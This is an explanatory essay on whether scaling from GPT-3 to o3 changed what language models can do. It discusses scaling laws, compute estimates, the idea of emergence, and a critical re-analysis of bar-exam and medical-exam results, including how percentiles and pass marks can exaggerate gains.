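# Scaling and capability jumps from GPT-3 to o3: does scale change what AI systems can do, or only how fast they do it?

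## What grew between GPT-3 and o3, and what counts as a change in kind?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and by choosing one piece after another it can write a letter, answer an exam question or produce working code. Scaling means building these models with more resources, mainly text and computation. Between GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020, and o3, which it released in April 2025, models went from failing tests that lawyers, doctors and programmers have to pass to matching or beating many of the people who pass them. People agree that the models improved, but disagree about whether scale gave them abilities that smaller models lacked altogether or only made them faster and cheaper at work that smaller models could somehow have done.

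### How a model trains, and what more compute buys

The pieces of text, called tokens, are whole words or parts of longer ones. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which probabilities it produces, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start at random values, and pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, adjusts them. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, as they report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. No one types in rules of grammar or facts about apples. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify how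 the network learns from data and find out what it can do only by testing it afterwards.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was one, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average this over text that the model did not see in training.

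Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, in the training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.1 × 10²³.

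As compute grows, loss falls, and it falls very regularly. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full 175 billion, and the losses stayed close to a curve that earlier researchers had fitted to much smaller training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the general form of such a curve, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute will remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constant a sets the scale of the part that compute can reduce, and b, a small negative number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

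OpenAI did not publish its fitted constants, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that c is 1.5, b is −0.05, and the reducible part of the loss, aC^b, is 1.0, for a total loss of 2.50. Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which lowers the total loss to 2.39. The (geometric) average probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 8.2% to about 9.2%. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.29. Halving the reducible part would take roughly a million times the original compute.

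On linear axes the curve flattens, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, contrasts this with the popular impression that models get exponentially better as compute increases. The law also requires model size and the amount of training text to grow along with compute, or whichever lags behind becomes a bottleneck.

Nothing in such a curve looks like a new ability. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, while people who use a model care how well it does particular tasks. A drop of 0.11 could be a small improvement everywhere or a large improvement on the few tokens that matter on a bar exam, and the formula would give the same result in both cases.

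### The models from GPT-3 to o3

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to work out its compute. It withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, and every figure in circulation since then is an estimate. The estimates in the table below come from *Compute-intensive models*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

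| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ (from published figures) | Pre-training at 175 billion parameters, with no later stage |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ (estimate, speculative) | A further stage of fine-tuning and feedback from human raters |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate; 90% interval 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵) | Much more pre-training; images as well as text as input |
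| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ (estimate, speculative) | One model trained end to end on text, images and sound |
| o1 | Preview September 2024, full release December 2024 | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on hard problems, with a long chain of thought before the answer |
| o3 | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 | Undisclosed | About ten times more of the same reinforcement learning |

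The compute estimates are uncertain, and a figure that Epoch AI labels "speculative" could be up to thirty times too high or too low. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from what it could learn about the hardware and the length of the training run. It had less information about GPT-4o, so it took models whose compute is known, fitted a curve relating compute to score on each of several benchmarks, and read off the compute that matched GPT-4o's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate made this way also can't be used as evidence that scores rise with compute, because the method assumes that they do.

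With those cautions, the table shows that compute rose about eightfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and about eightfold again from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The total increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was nearly seventyfold, with a range of 26 to 142 times based on Epoch's interval. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the estimated increase is less than twofold, well inside the margin of error. The public evidence does not show another seventyfold increase in pre-training compute between GPT-4 and o3.

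Training methods had started to change even earlier. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) on GPT-3.5. In RL, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Human raters provided the scores, and the method made the models better at doing what a user asks. Wolfe points out that OpenAI had already applied it to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built on GPT-3 itself. Little or none of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from extra pre-training.

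### Three ways to spend compute

Since o1, "scale" has been ambiguous, because a developer can increase the compute used for pre-training, RL training, or answering questions.

The RL training behind o1 and o3 differs from the rater-driven kind. The model works through difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, gets feedback on its solutions, and so learns to write long chains of reasoning that tend to end in correct answers. Outsiders have to infer how much compute OpenAI spent on this. At o3's launch, the company showed a chart that put o3 at ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI interprets the chart as counting only RL compute. An early version of o1 appears on it at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and that version already scored around 25% on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils. It would be very unlikely to score that high if the chart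 showed all the compute used to train it.

Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with scores close to o1's, cost about a million dollars and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model, but about twice what GPT-3's entire training run used. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got impressive scores with an RL stage of less than 10²⁰ FLOP, after first training on worked examples that one of OpenAI's reasoning models had written. So a good score is weak evidence of how much RL went into a model. The RL compute for OpenAI's own reasoning models up to the December 2024 preview of o3 is unknown, and Epoch AI assumes it was anywhere from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

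Test-time compute is the arithmetic a model performs while it answers. This arithmetic does not change the model's parameters and must be repeated for every question. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. For a model of GPT-3's size, a 100-token reply therefore takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, and the same reply preceded by 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as almost ninety million of these longer replies.

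The o1 and o3 results reflect the combined effect of all three kinds of compute, so Epoch AI declined to estimate the models' training compute from their scores. Before any of these models existed, Wei and colleagues used "scale" to mean only training compute and number of parameters. Total training compute doesn't have to rise from one flagship model to the next. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

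### Absent, sharp, unpredictable

"Scale changes what AI systems can do" might mean that an ability goes from absent to present, that performance stays flat over a long range of scales and then climbs steeply, or that nobody could have predicted the change from smaller models. Writers on the subject often treat these as one claim, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

A change in performance can bring a new ability, happen suddenly or be unexpected, and any one of these can occur without the other two. For example, a child who can't swim starts lessons, manages two metres unaided, then four, then ten, and after a year swims fifty. The child has gained a new ability, but gradually, and an instructor who has taught hundreds of children could have predicted the progress. If a child who already swims fifty metres puts on flippers, the time drops at once from seventy seconds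 to fifty. This change is sudden, but everybody expected it, and the child could already swim. A club swimmer whose coach has ruled out any further progress gets faster by a few hundredths of a second a week for three years. The coach didn't expect this improvement, but it is gradual and brings no new ability.

Wei and colleagues' definition, which set the terms of the debate, blurs this distinction. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Taken literally, this covers only the change from absent to present. But they add that such abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and in their typical case, performance stays near chance up to a critical threshold and then rises sharply. Unpredictability doesn't follow from the definition, as the example of the child in swimming lessons shows. CSET similarly objects that the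 formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both matter to the paper's claims.

Wei and colleagues meant unpredictability in a narrow sense. They meant that an ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating smaller models' scores on the same task, so a better method might still predict it. They also did not consider the threshold for an ability fixed, since better training data could give a smaller model the same ability.

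Testing each of these claims also requires choosing how to measure it. An ability may seem "absent" only because of how the model was prompted. CSET notes that a test can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that telling a finished model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. Whether an improvement looks "sharp" depends on what it is plotted against. GPT-4 came less than four months after GPT-3.5 but used perhaps eight times the compute, so the same improvement looks steeper against time than against compute. And because nobody outside OpenAI could test any models in between, the public could not have distinguished a steady climb from a sudden leap.

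### Where the idea came from

The idea that quantity can turn into quality is much older than language models, but this literature takes it from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains what "different" means there. Describing water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every particle, but describing it as a fluid takes only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. These quantities obey their own rules, which can be stated without reference to molecules. The large system is different in the sense that a new and much shorter description now works for it, and this change need not be abrupt.

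Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, brought the essay into the discussion of AI with a January 2022 blog post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022). The post used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases. One of its examples was uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction when enough of it is packed together. Another was people, some of whom can stop farming and specialise when enough of them live in one place. The nuclear reaction starts at a threshold, whereas specialisation develops over generations. Steinhardt counted both as emergence and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp cases.

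Later that year Wei and colleagues adopted the definition, crediting both Anderson and Steinhardt, but they used "phase transition" to describe the change in emergent abilities generally. Sharpness had become part of the standard picture, although Anderson's idea did not need it and Steinhardt had treated it as optional. Some of the later dispute over whether emergence is "real" is about sharpness.

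Krakauer and colleagues want to return to an older meaning of "emergence", reserving the word for cases where good performance goes together with a new, compressed representation inside the network, which relates to the network's parameters roughly as pressure relates to molecules. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find such a representation, because a benchmark score can jump without one or rise smoothly with one. CSET, by contrast, observes that in the broad sense used for ant colonies and markets, everything a neural network learns is emergent, because people design only its basic structure and training procedure. That may well be right, but it doesn't help distinguish o3 from GPT-3.

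### The same work, only faster

The rival view is that a bigger model does the same kind of work as a smaller one, only faster, more cheaply or with fewer mistakes. Krakauer and colleagues compare language models to calculators, which have long outdone people at arithmetic, though nobody thinks them intelligent for it. They expect these models to overtake people on many tasks in much the same way, by adding one competence after another. They call this doing "more with more", whereas a gifted mathematician does more with less, by carrying a few ideas across many problems.

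This argument is about intelligence rather than ability, so one can accept all of it and still hold that o3 does things GPT-3 could never do. Higher scores alone would not refute it, because it concerns what happens inside the model. It is mostly irrelevant to a hospital or law firm deciding which tasks to give a machine.

The deflationary claim with practical consequences is that the smaller model would have got there eventually, given more attempts, more hours or more help, so scale only made it faster. This can be tested, at least in principle. If a thousand tries by an old model contain the answer that a new model gives on its first, and there is some way to pick that answer out, then much of what scale added was speed. If even a million tries do not contain it, scale added something other than speed.

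Even a clear answer to that would leave a complication, because a change in quantity alone can make a new capability possible. Steinhardt illustrates this with the history of machine translation. The idea of translating by statistics dates from 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The method needed millions of sentences of parallel text, and a gigabyte of storage still cost more than $100,000 in 1981. By 1990 it cost about $9,000. Disks still did the same job, but their lower price made it practical to use a method that had been out of reach for four decades.

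## How large was the jump on the bar examination?

The best-known leap of this period came on the American bar examination, which law graduates normally must pass to practise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the 90th percentile, higher than about 90% of test takers. It put GPT-3.5, released less than four months earlier, at around the 10th. These percentiles depend a good deal on which test takers the models are compared with and on how percentiles work, but GPT-3.5 failed the exam and GPT-4 passed it.

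### The exam and its 400 points

Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, a twelve-hour test over two days written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, most of which describe an invented dispute and offer four answers. Six essays are worth 120 points. The remaining 80 come from two "performance tests", each of which gives candidates a file of documents, a small library of legal sources, and 90 minutes to write something like a memo for a senior lawyer. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273, and 270 is enough in most of them. Strong marks on one part can make up for weak marks on another. Candidates typically have seven years of higher education, but about one in five fails at the first attempt.

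The NCBE adjusts multiple-choice scores for the difficulty of each exam, so scores from different sittings are comparable (The Bar Examiner, 2026). The national average in July 2026 was 140.7 out of 200, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026). GPT-4 scored 158.

### From guessing to passing

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a multiple-choice practice exam (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). They did 107 runs, using seven styles of prompt and several settings. They got the best results by asking the model to rank its top three answers, and its first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, and students average 68%. In many states, roughly 60% is enough to pass if the written work is adequate.

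The model's other choices were also informative, since the correct answer was among its top two 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bommarito and Katz predicted, based partly on what they had heard about GPT-4, that a model might pass within 0 to 18 months, and one did in less than three months.

For Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, the next step was to run a newer practice paper on most of the OpenAI models then available:

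| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ada (small) | 8.5% |
| Curie (small) | 22.8% |
| Babbage (small) | 23.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT (early version) | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

Ada's 8.5% is far worse than guessing, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the test questions and did not find them.

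This roughly matches the pattern that Wei and colleagues called emergence, in which small models do no better than chance and larger ones increasingly exceed it. Compute grew roughly eightfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and again from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Accuracy rose by 11 to 15 percentage points with the first increase and by 27 to 31 with the second. Progress appears to accelerate, but the evidence comes from very few models and rough compute estimates, and the training methods changed too. Accuracy also gives no credit when a model ranks the correct answer second, as GPT-3.5 often did.

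A law professor and a practising lawyer, who had both co-written the paper, marked the written answers out of six, where four usually counts as a pass. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance tests. On a question about expert witnesses, for example, GPT-4 covered all four requirements for admitting their testimony, while ChatGPT missed one and discussed a rule that the question had not raised. GPT-4 also made mistakes, including a faulty analysis of the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property law rule that many students also get wrong.

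Katz and colleagues added the scores for each part and got totals of 297 for GPT-4 and 213 for ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch figures came from the same exercise and were 298 for GPT-4 and 213 for the model it called GPT-3.5.

### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI cited no source for the one it gave. The only explanation was a footnote in a draft of the Katz paper, which mentioned a chart from a recent sitting. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined the publicly available charts. A score of 300 does fall at the 90th percentile on the chart Illinois released for February 2019.

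Comparing GPT-4 with February candidates is a problem because many of them have already failed the exam. Most candidates take it in July, soon after law school. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. When Martínez used the July chart instead, GPT-4's percentile fell to about the 68th.

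The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part alone. No percentile chart exists for first-timers, so Martínez estimated one. The NCBE gives first-timers' average multiple-choice score as 143.8, and examiners scale the written part to match, so the average total should be about 287.6. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, Martínez calculated its width from New York's pass mark and pass rate. GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile of this estimated group.

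The last comparison is with people who passed, since those are the ones who become lawyers. About 31% of first-timers fall below 270. GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-timers, so after the removal of everyone below 270 it is ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, but its table and this arithmetic both give 45%.)

| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 multiple choice | GPT-4 written | GPT-3.5 overall |
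|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-time candidates (estimated) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| Those who passed (estimated) | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0th |

GPT-3.5 also drops, from the 10th percentile that OpenAI reported to the 1st or 2nd. The gain among first-time test-takers is therefore 60 percentile points, compared with 80 in OpenAI's figures.

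The bottom row compares GPT-4 only with people who passed, so even someone at the 0th percentile, with a score of exactly 270, has passed. The 15th percentile for written work is the least reliable number in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, but some of those people pass because they do well on the multiple-choice questions. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's rank a little.

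Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when it first appeared. They told Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that the 90th-percentile estimate was conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. Neither point addresses the objection about February. GPT-4's multiple-choice score alone reaches the 95th percentile of February candidates, but only the 79th among first-time takers.

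### The essay marks

Martínez accepted the multiple-choice score. He repeated the test fifty times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. He was more concerned about the essay marks. In a real sitting, trained graders use a detailed point sheet for each question, do not know whose answer they are reading, and first mark 30 practice essays to make their marking consistent. The two authors who marked GPT-4's essays had no such sheet, reported no training in bar grading, and knew they were marking a model's answers. They compared the essays with good answers from real candidates, but nobody knows what marks those answers had received. Other lawyers who read a selection of GPT-4's essays without knowing their source gave marks as high or higher, though they too seem to have worked without the official materials.

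The conversion to points is a further problem. It turns a score of 4.2 out of 6 into the same proportion of the points available, which gives 84 of 120 for essays and 56 of 80 for performance tests. Real examiners scale written marks to the spread of multiple-choice scores, so the same 4.2 might have earned somewhat more or fewer points.

Even trained graders disagree a lot about legal essays. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that three qualified examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. They agreed that its conclusion was correct and that it left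 out a decisive section of the code, but the grading rules did not specify how many marks to deduct for the omission.

Small errors in the marks would affect GPT-4's rank much more than whether it passed. Martínez calculates that nine fewer points on the written part would drop it from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers on that part, and below the 5th among those who passed. Its total would fall below 270 only if the written work had been overmarked by more than 28 points, meaning a true average under 3.4 out of 6 instead of 4.2. That is possible with marking this informal, but it would take a large error in one direction across eight separate questions.

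### How a percentile stretches a gain

A candidate's percentile is the percentage of test takers who scored lower. Exam scores cluster in the middle, so a few extra points there raise a percentile much more than the same points near the bottom.

As an illustration, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 288 and a standard deviation of 35 points, close to what Martínez's estimates imply for first-timers. About two-thirds of candidates then score between 253 and 323. Now imagine a series of models, each exactly 20 points better than the one before:

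| Score | 208 | 228 | 248 | 268 | 288 | 308 | 328 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 1st | 4th | 13th | 28th | 50th | 72nd | 87th | 96th |

As the score rises steadily, the percentile hardly moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. Going from 208 to 228 overtakes about 3 candidates in 100, and going from 268 to 288 overtakes about 22. The real July chart from Illinois shows the same pattern. Going from 220 to 240 adds 6 percentile points, and going from 290 to 310 adds 23.

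Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Martínez gave GPT-4 only the questions, it scored about 150 on the multiple-choice part. Worked examples and a carefully written prompt raised its score to about 164, moving it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers.

So the 80-point leap in percentile partly reflects where the two scores fell on the curve. The score still rose by 85 points out of 400, about 2.4 standard deviations on this illustrative curve, which is a big improvement. GPT-3.5 was 47 points below the most lenient state's pass mark, and GPT-4 was 25 points above the strictest state's. Correcting the percentiles doesn't change the fact that GPT-3.5 clearly failed and GPT-4 clearly passed. But this is weaker evidence of a sudden change, because examiners set the pass mark on a continuous scale, and a steadily improving model would also cross it between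 one release and the next.

### Reasoning models and the top of the scale

Scores have also risen on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reading and reasoning rather than knowledge of law. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 88th. The Center for AI Policy, in *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024), estimated that o1 was at the 98th or 99th. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents a perfect score by a model on an official test. Removing the reasoning that models write before they answer lowered the best models' scores by up to 8 percentage points, so some of the gain depends on that reasoning.

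*AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), published by Descrybe, which sells a legal AI system, gives results for the NCBE's Complete Practice Exam, the same product on which GPT-4 had scored 75.7%. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 93.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%, while Descrybe's own system got all 200 questions right. LawNext's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) notes that the company ran each question only once per system and could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Taken at face value, the scores mean that the best general-purpose model makes about a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-4 did. Of the 52 wrong answers from the three general models, 49 came with confident, well-organised reasoning.

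In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave o3 eight of their final exams, a harder test than multiple choice, and graded it on the same curve as their students. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) lists three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. GPT-4-turbo had earned grades between B+ and D three semesters earlier. A year after testing o3, the professors tried GPT-5.5, which did no better according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), with two A+s, a B+ and the rest in the A range.

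The professors suggest that performance may have reached a plateau, but acknowledge that eight exams are a small sample. Grades are also a poor measure of progress at this level. A+ is the highest grade, so a model that already gets several of them could improve a great deal without its grades showing it.

Results from outside the United States are weaker. In the Thai study, eight models and 42 students answered three new essay questions, and the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the students 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point behind the best student. Three of the eight models reached the pass mark of 15 according to the table of scores, although the number given in the text is two. In Taiwan, *TW-LegalBench (2026)* found that five models met the standard for the bar exam and none met the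 higher one for judges and prosecutors, with other models marking the answers. GPT-4's comfortable pass in 2023 was on an American exam in English, and that result doesn't automatically generalize to other legal systems.

### Exam questions and legal work

The best models now score about the same on short legal questions. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's leaderboard for LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, in October with 88.6%, and the next ten models were within two points of it (*LegalBench*, 2026).

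Models still differ in how well they do longer legal work. *Legal Research Bench (2026)*, also from Vals AI, has 413 expert-written research questions. A model has to find the governing law, check that it is still valid, reconcile conflicting authorities and write an answer, and it gets credit only if everything is right. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of thirteen models, met that standard on 42.9% of the questions. Models that took more steps or cost more to run were not more accurate.

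The strict marking accounts for part of the contrast. On a test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% overall but got a perfect score on only 43% of tasks, as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026). A lawyer may care more about the 43%, since one missing authority can make a memo unusable.

These harder scores are also rising quickly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work (2026)* records a rise from about 7% in May to 25% in October on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of longer assignments. Under all-or-nothing marking, such a rise can come from a fairly modest improvement. If a task has ten independent parts, raising the success rate on each part from 77% to 87% raises the rate of perfect results from 7% to 25%.

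## What changed in medical diagnosis?

Researchers first tested language models on medical licensing questions, then on diagnosing patients from written records, and more recently on advising members of the public and interviewing patients in a clinic. Scores rose a great deal between GPT-3.5 and o3, but a model with a higher score did not always help the people using it.

### Licensing questions

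To practise in the United States, doctors must pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Most of it is multiple choice, and candidates need to get about 60% of those questions right. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues bought official practice questions and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with five solved examples in each prompt. On a set of 2,173 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and GPT-4 scored 86.7%. On a shorter sample exam, they scored 58.8% and 86.7%.

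GPT-3.5 failed by one to six points, and GPT-4 passed by almost 27. A score one point below passing already reflects a lot of medical knowledge. Earlier results on MedQA, a public collection of similar questions, show that even weaker models had some. Guessing would score 25% on its four-option version.

| Model | How researchers asked | Correct on MedQA (US questions) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Question only | 46.0% |
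| GPT-3.5 | Question only | 50.8% |
| Codex | 100 written-out attempts, combined | 60.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | A few solved examples | 60.3% |
| Med-PaLM | Several written-out attempts, combined | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | Question only | 78.9% |

Every model in the table showed some medical knowledge, which improved from fair to good across the models, with an unusually big step at GPT-4. OpenAI's later fine-tuning does not explain that step, because the pre-trained version of GPT-4 did slightly better than the released one on most of these tests. The table does not include the original GPT-3. Its closest relative there is InstructGPT, and another is Codex, which OpenAI trained to write code. Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM are Google models, the second adapted for medicine. The prompts differ too much for the scores to form a single curve.

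A less famous result comes closer to a change in kind. Nori and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at the same level of confidence. GPT-4's confidence was therefore much more useful than GPT-3.5's for deciding whether to rely on an answer.

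The exam scores may overstate GPT-4's ability for two reasons. First, GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. When researchers tried to get it to reproduce them, it never produced even half of one, although it could recite items from another well-known test almost word for word. This is evidence against memorization, but the method can miss memorized questions. Second, exam questions can be easier than they look. This version of GPT-4 could not see images, yet it correctly answered 70% of the questions in the larger set that referred to one. One question included a photograph of a patient's oesophagus, but the description of heartburn after late meals was enough to answer it.

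A pass mark can also make a moderate gain in scores look all-or-nothing. In *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024), GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297 specialist exams, while two successive versions of GPT-4 passed 184 and 222. Because the pass mark was 60%, a candidate whose score rose from 55% to 65% on every exam would go from passing none to passing all of them. GPT-4's results also varied by field, with the earlier version passing at least one exam in neurology and in family medicine but failing every exam in orthodontics and several other branches of dentistry.

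Percentiles can exaggerate gains even more, as they did on the bar exam. Trainee plastic surgeons in the United States sit a 250-question exam every year, and most programmes expect them to reach at least the 30th percentile. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (Freedman and Nappier, 2023) reports that on the 2021 exam, GPT-3.5 answered 51% of questions correctly, which put it in the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 answered 78%, which put it in the 97th (the abstract says 99th). On the 2022 exam, the score rose from 54% to 75%, and the percentile from the 8th to the 88th.

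Freedman and Nappier had limited access to GPT-4, so on both exam papers they gave it only the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and assumed that it would get the others right. When they checked 25 of those others, GPT-4 missed three. If it missed the same proportion throughout, its 2021 score would be about 72%, or roughly the 85th percentile on a bell curve fitted to the two reported percentiles. The improvement would still be large, but GPT-4 would no longer be near the very top.

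### Diagnosis from a written case

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic software on the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which present difficult patients whose final diagnosis is known. These cases are harder than multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among a few wrong ones. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave 143 of the cases to o1-preview, the early release of o1. The model wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each patient. Two doctors scored each list from zero to five, with five meaning it contained the exact diagnosis.

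o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. No doctors attempted these cases for the study, but GPT-4 had attempted 70 of them for an earlier one. On those 70, GPT-4 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 73% of cases and o1-preview did so in 89%.

On average, that is another move from fair to good, though individual cases can look more dramatic. One patient had a rare form of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. o1-preview listed the disease first, while GPT-4 left it out of a list of ten possibilities that included lupus and valley fever. But each model gave only one list, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 would have found the disease on another attempt. The scoring was also generous. In a case of a rare skin infection, o1-preview got full marks for a list that had anthrax first and the right answer third.

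For other tests, Brodeur and colleagues had scores from doctors who had taken part in earlier studies:

| Test | Doctors | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| Five cases about what to do next for the patient (median score) | 34% | 42% | 86% |
| 80 written explanations of a diagnosis (share with a perfect score) | 35% | 59% | 98% |

In the first two rows, the doctors could use the internet and their usual medical references, but not a language model. GPT-4 was already near the top of the scale on the diagnostic cases, which left little room to improve. The researchers estimated that o1-preview scored 20 points higher than these doctors, but with only six cases, the difference was not quite statistically significant.

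The second row is the most striking. GPT-4 was only a little better than the doctors at planning a patient's care, and o1-preview scored twice as high as GPT-4. With five cases, the true gap between the two models could be anywhere from about 23 to 60 points, but even 23 would be a lot. The third row impresses me less because it mostly measures how complete the documentation is, not diagnosis.

On the same set of cases, o1-preview's first list of possible diagnoses was not reliably better than GPT-4's or the doctors' at including the dangerous diseases that a doctor must not miss.

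The model received all of these cases as tidy summaries. For a more realistic test, the researchers used the actual records of randomly chosen patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, included 76 patients. Its title, as cited in EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, no longer contains the word "superhuman". Two senior hospital doctors and o1 read the same records and listed up to five diagnoses at each of three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Two other doctors marked the lists without being told whether a doctor or o1 had written them, and usually could not tell.

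When patients arrived and their records contained the least information, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67% of them (51 patients), compared with 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two doctors, according to Ynetnews. By admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, so o1 was only two patients ahead of the better doctor. The published paper, as quoted by AfroTech, describes o1 as "nominally better than or on par with" the doctors. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o also did better than the doctors overall, so reasoning models were not the first to outperform them on this test.

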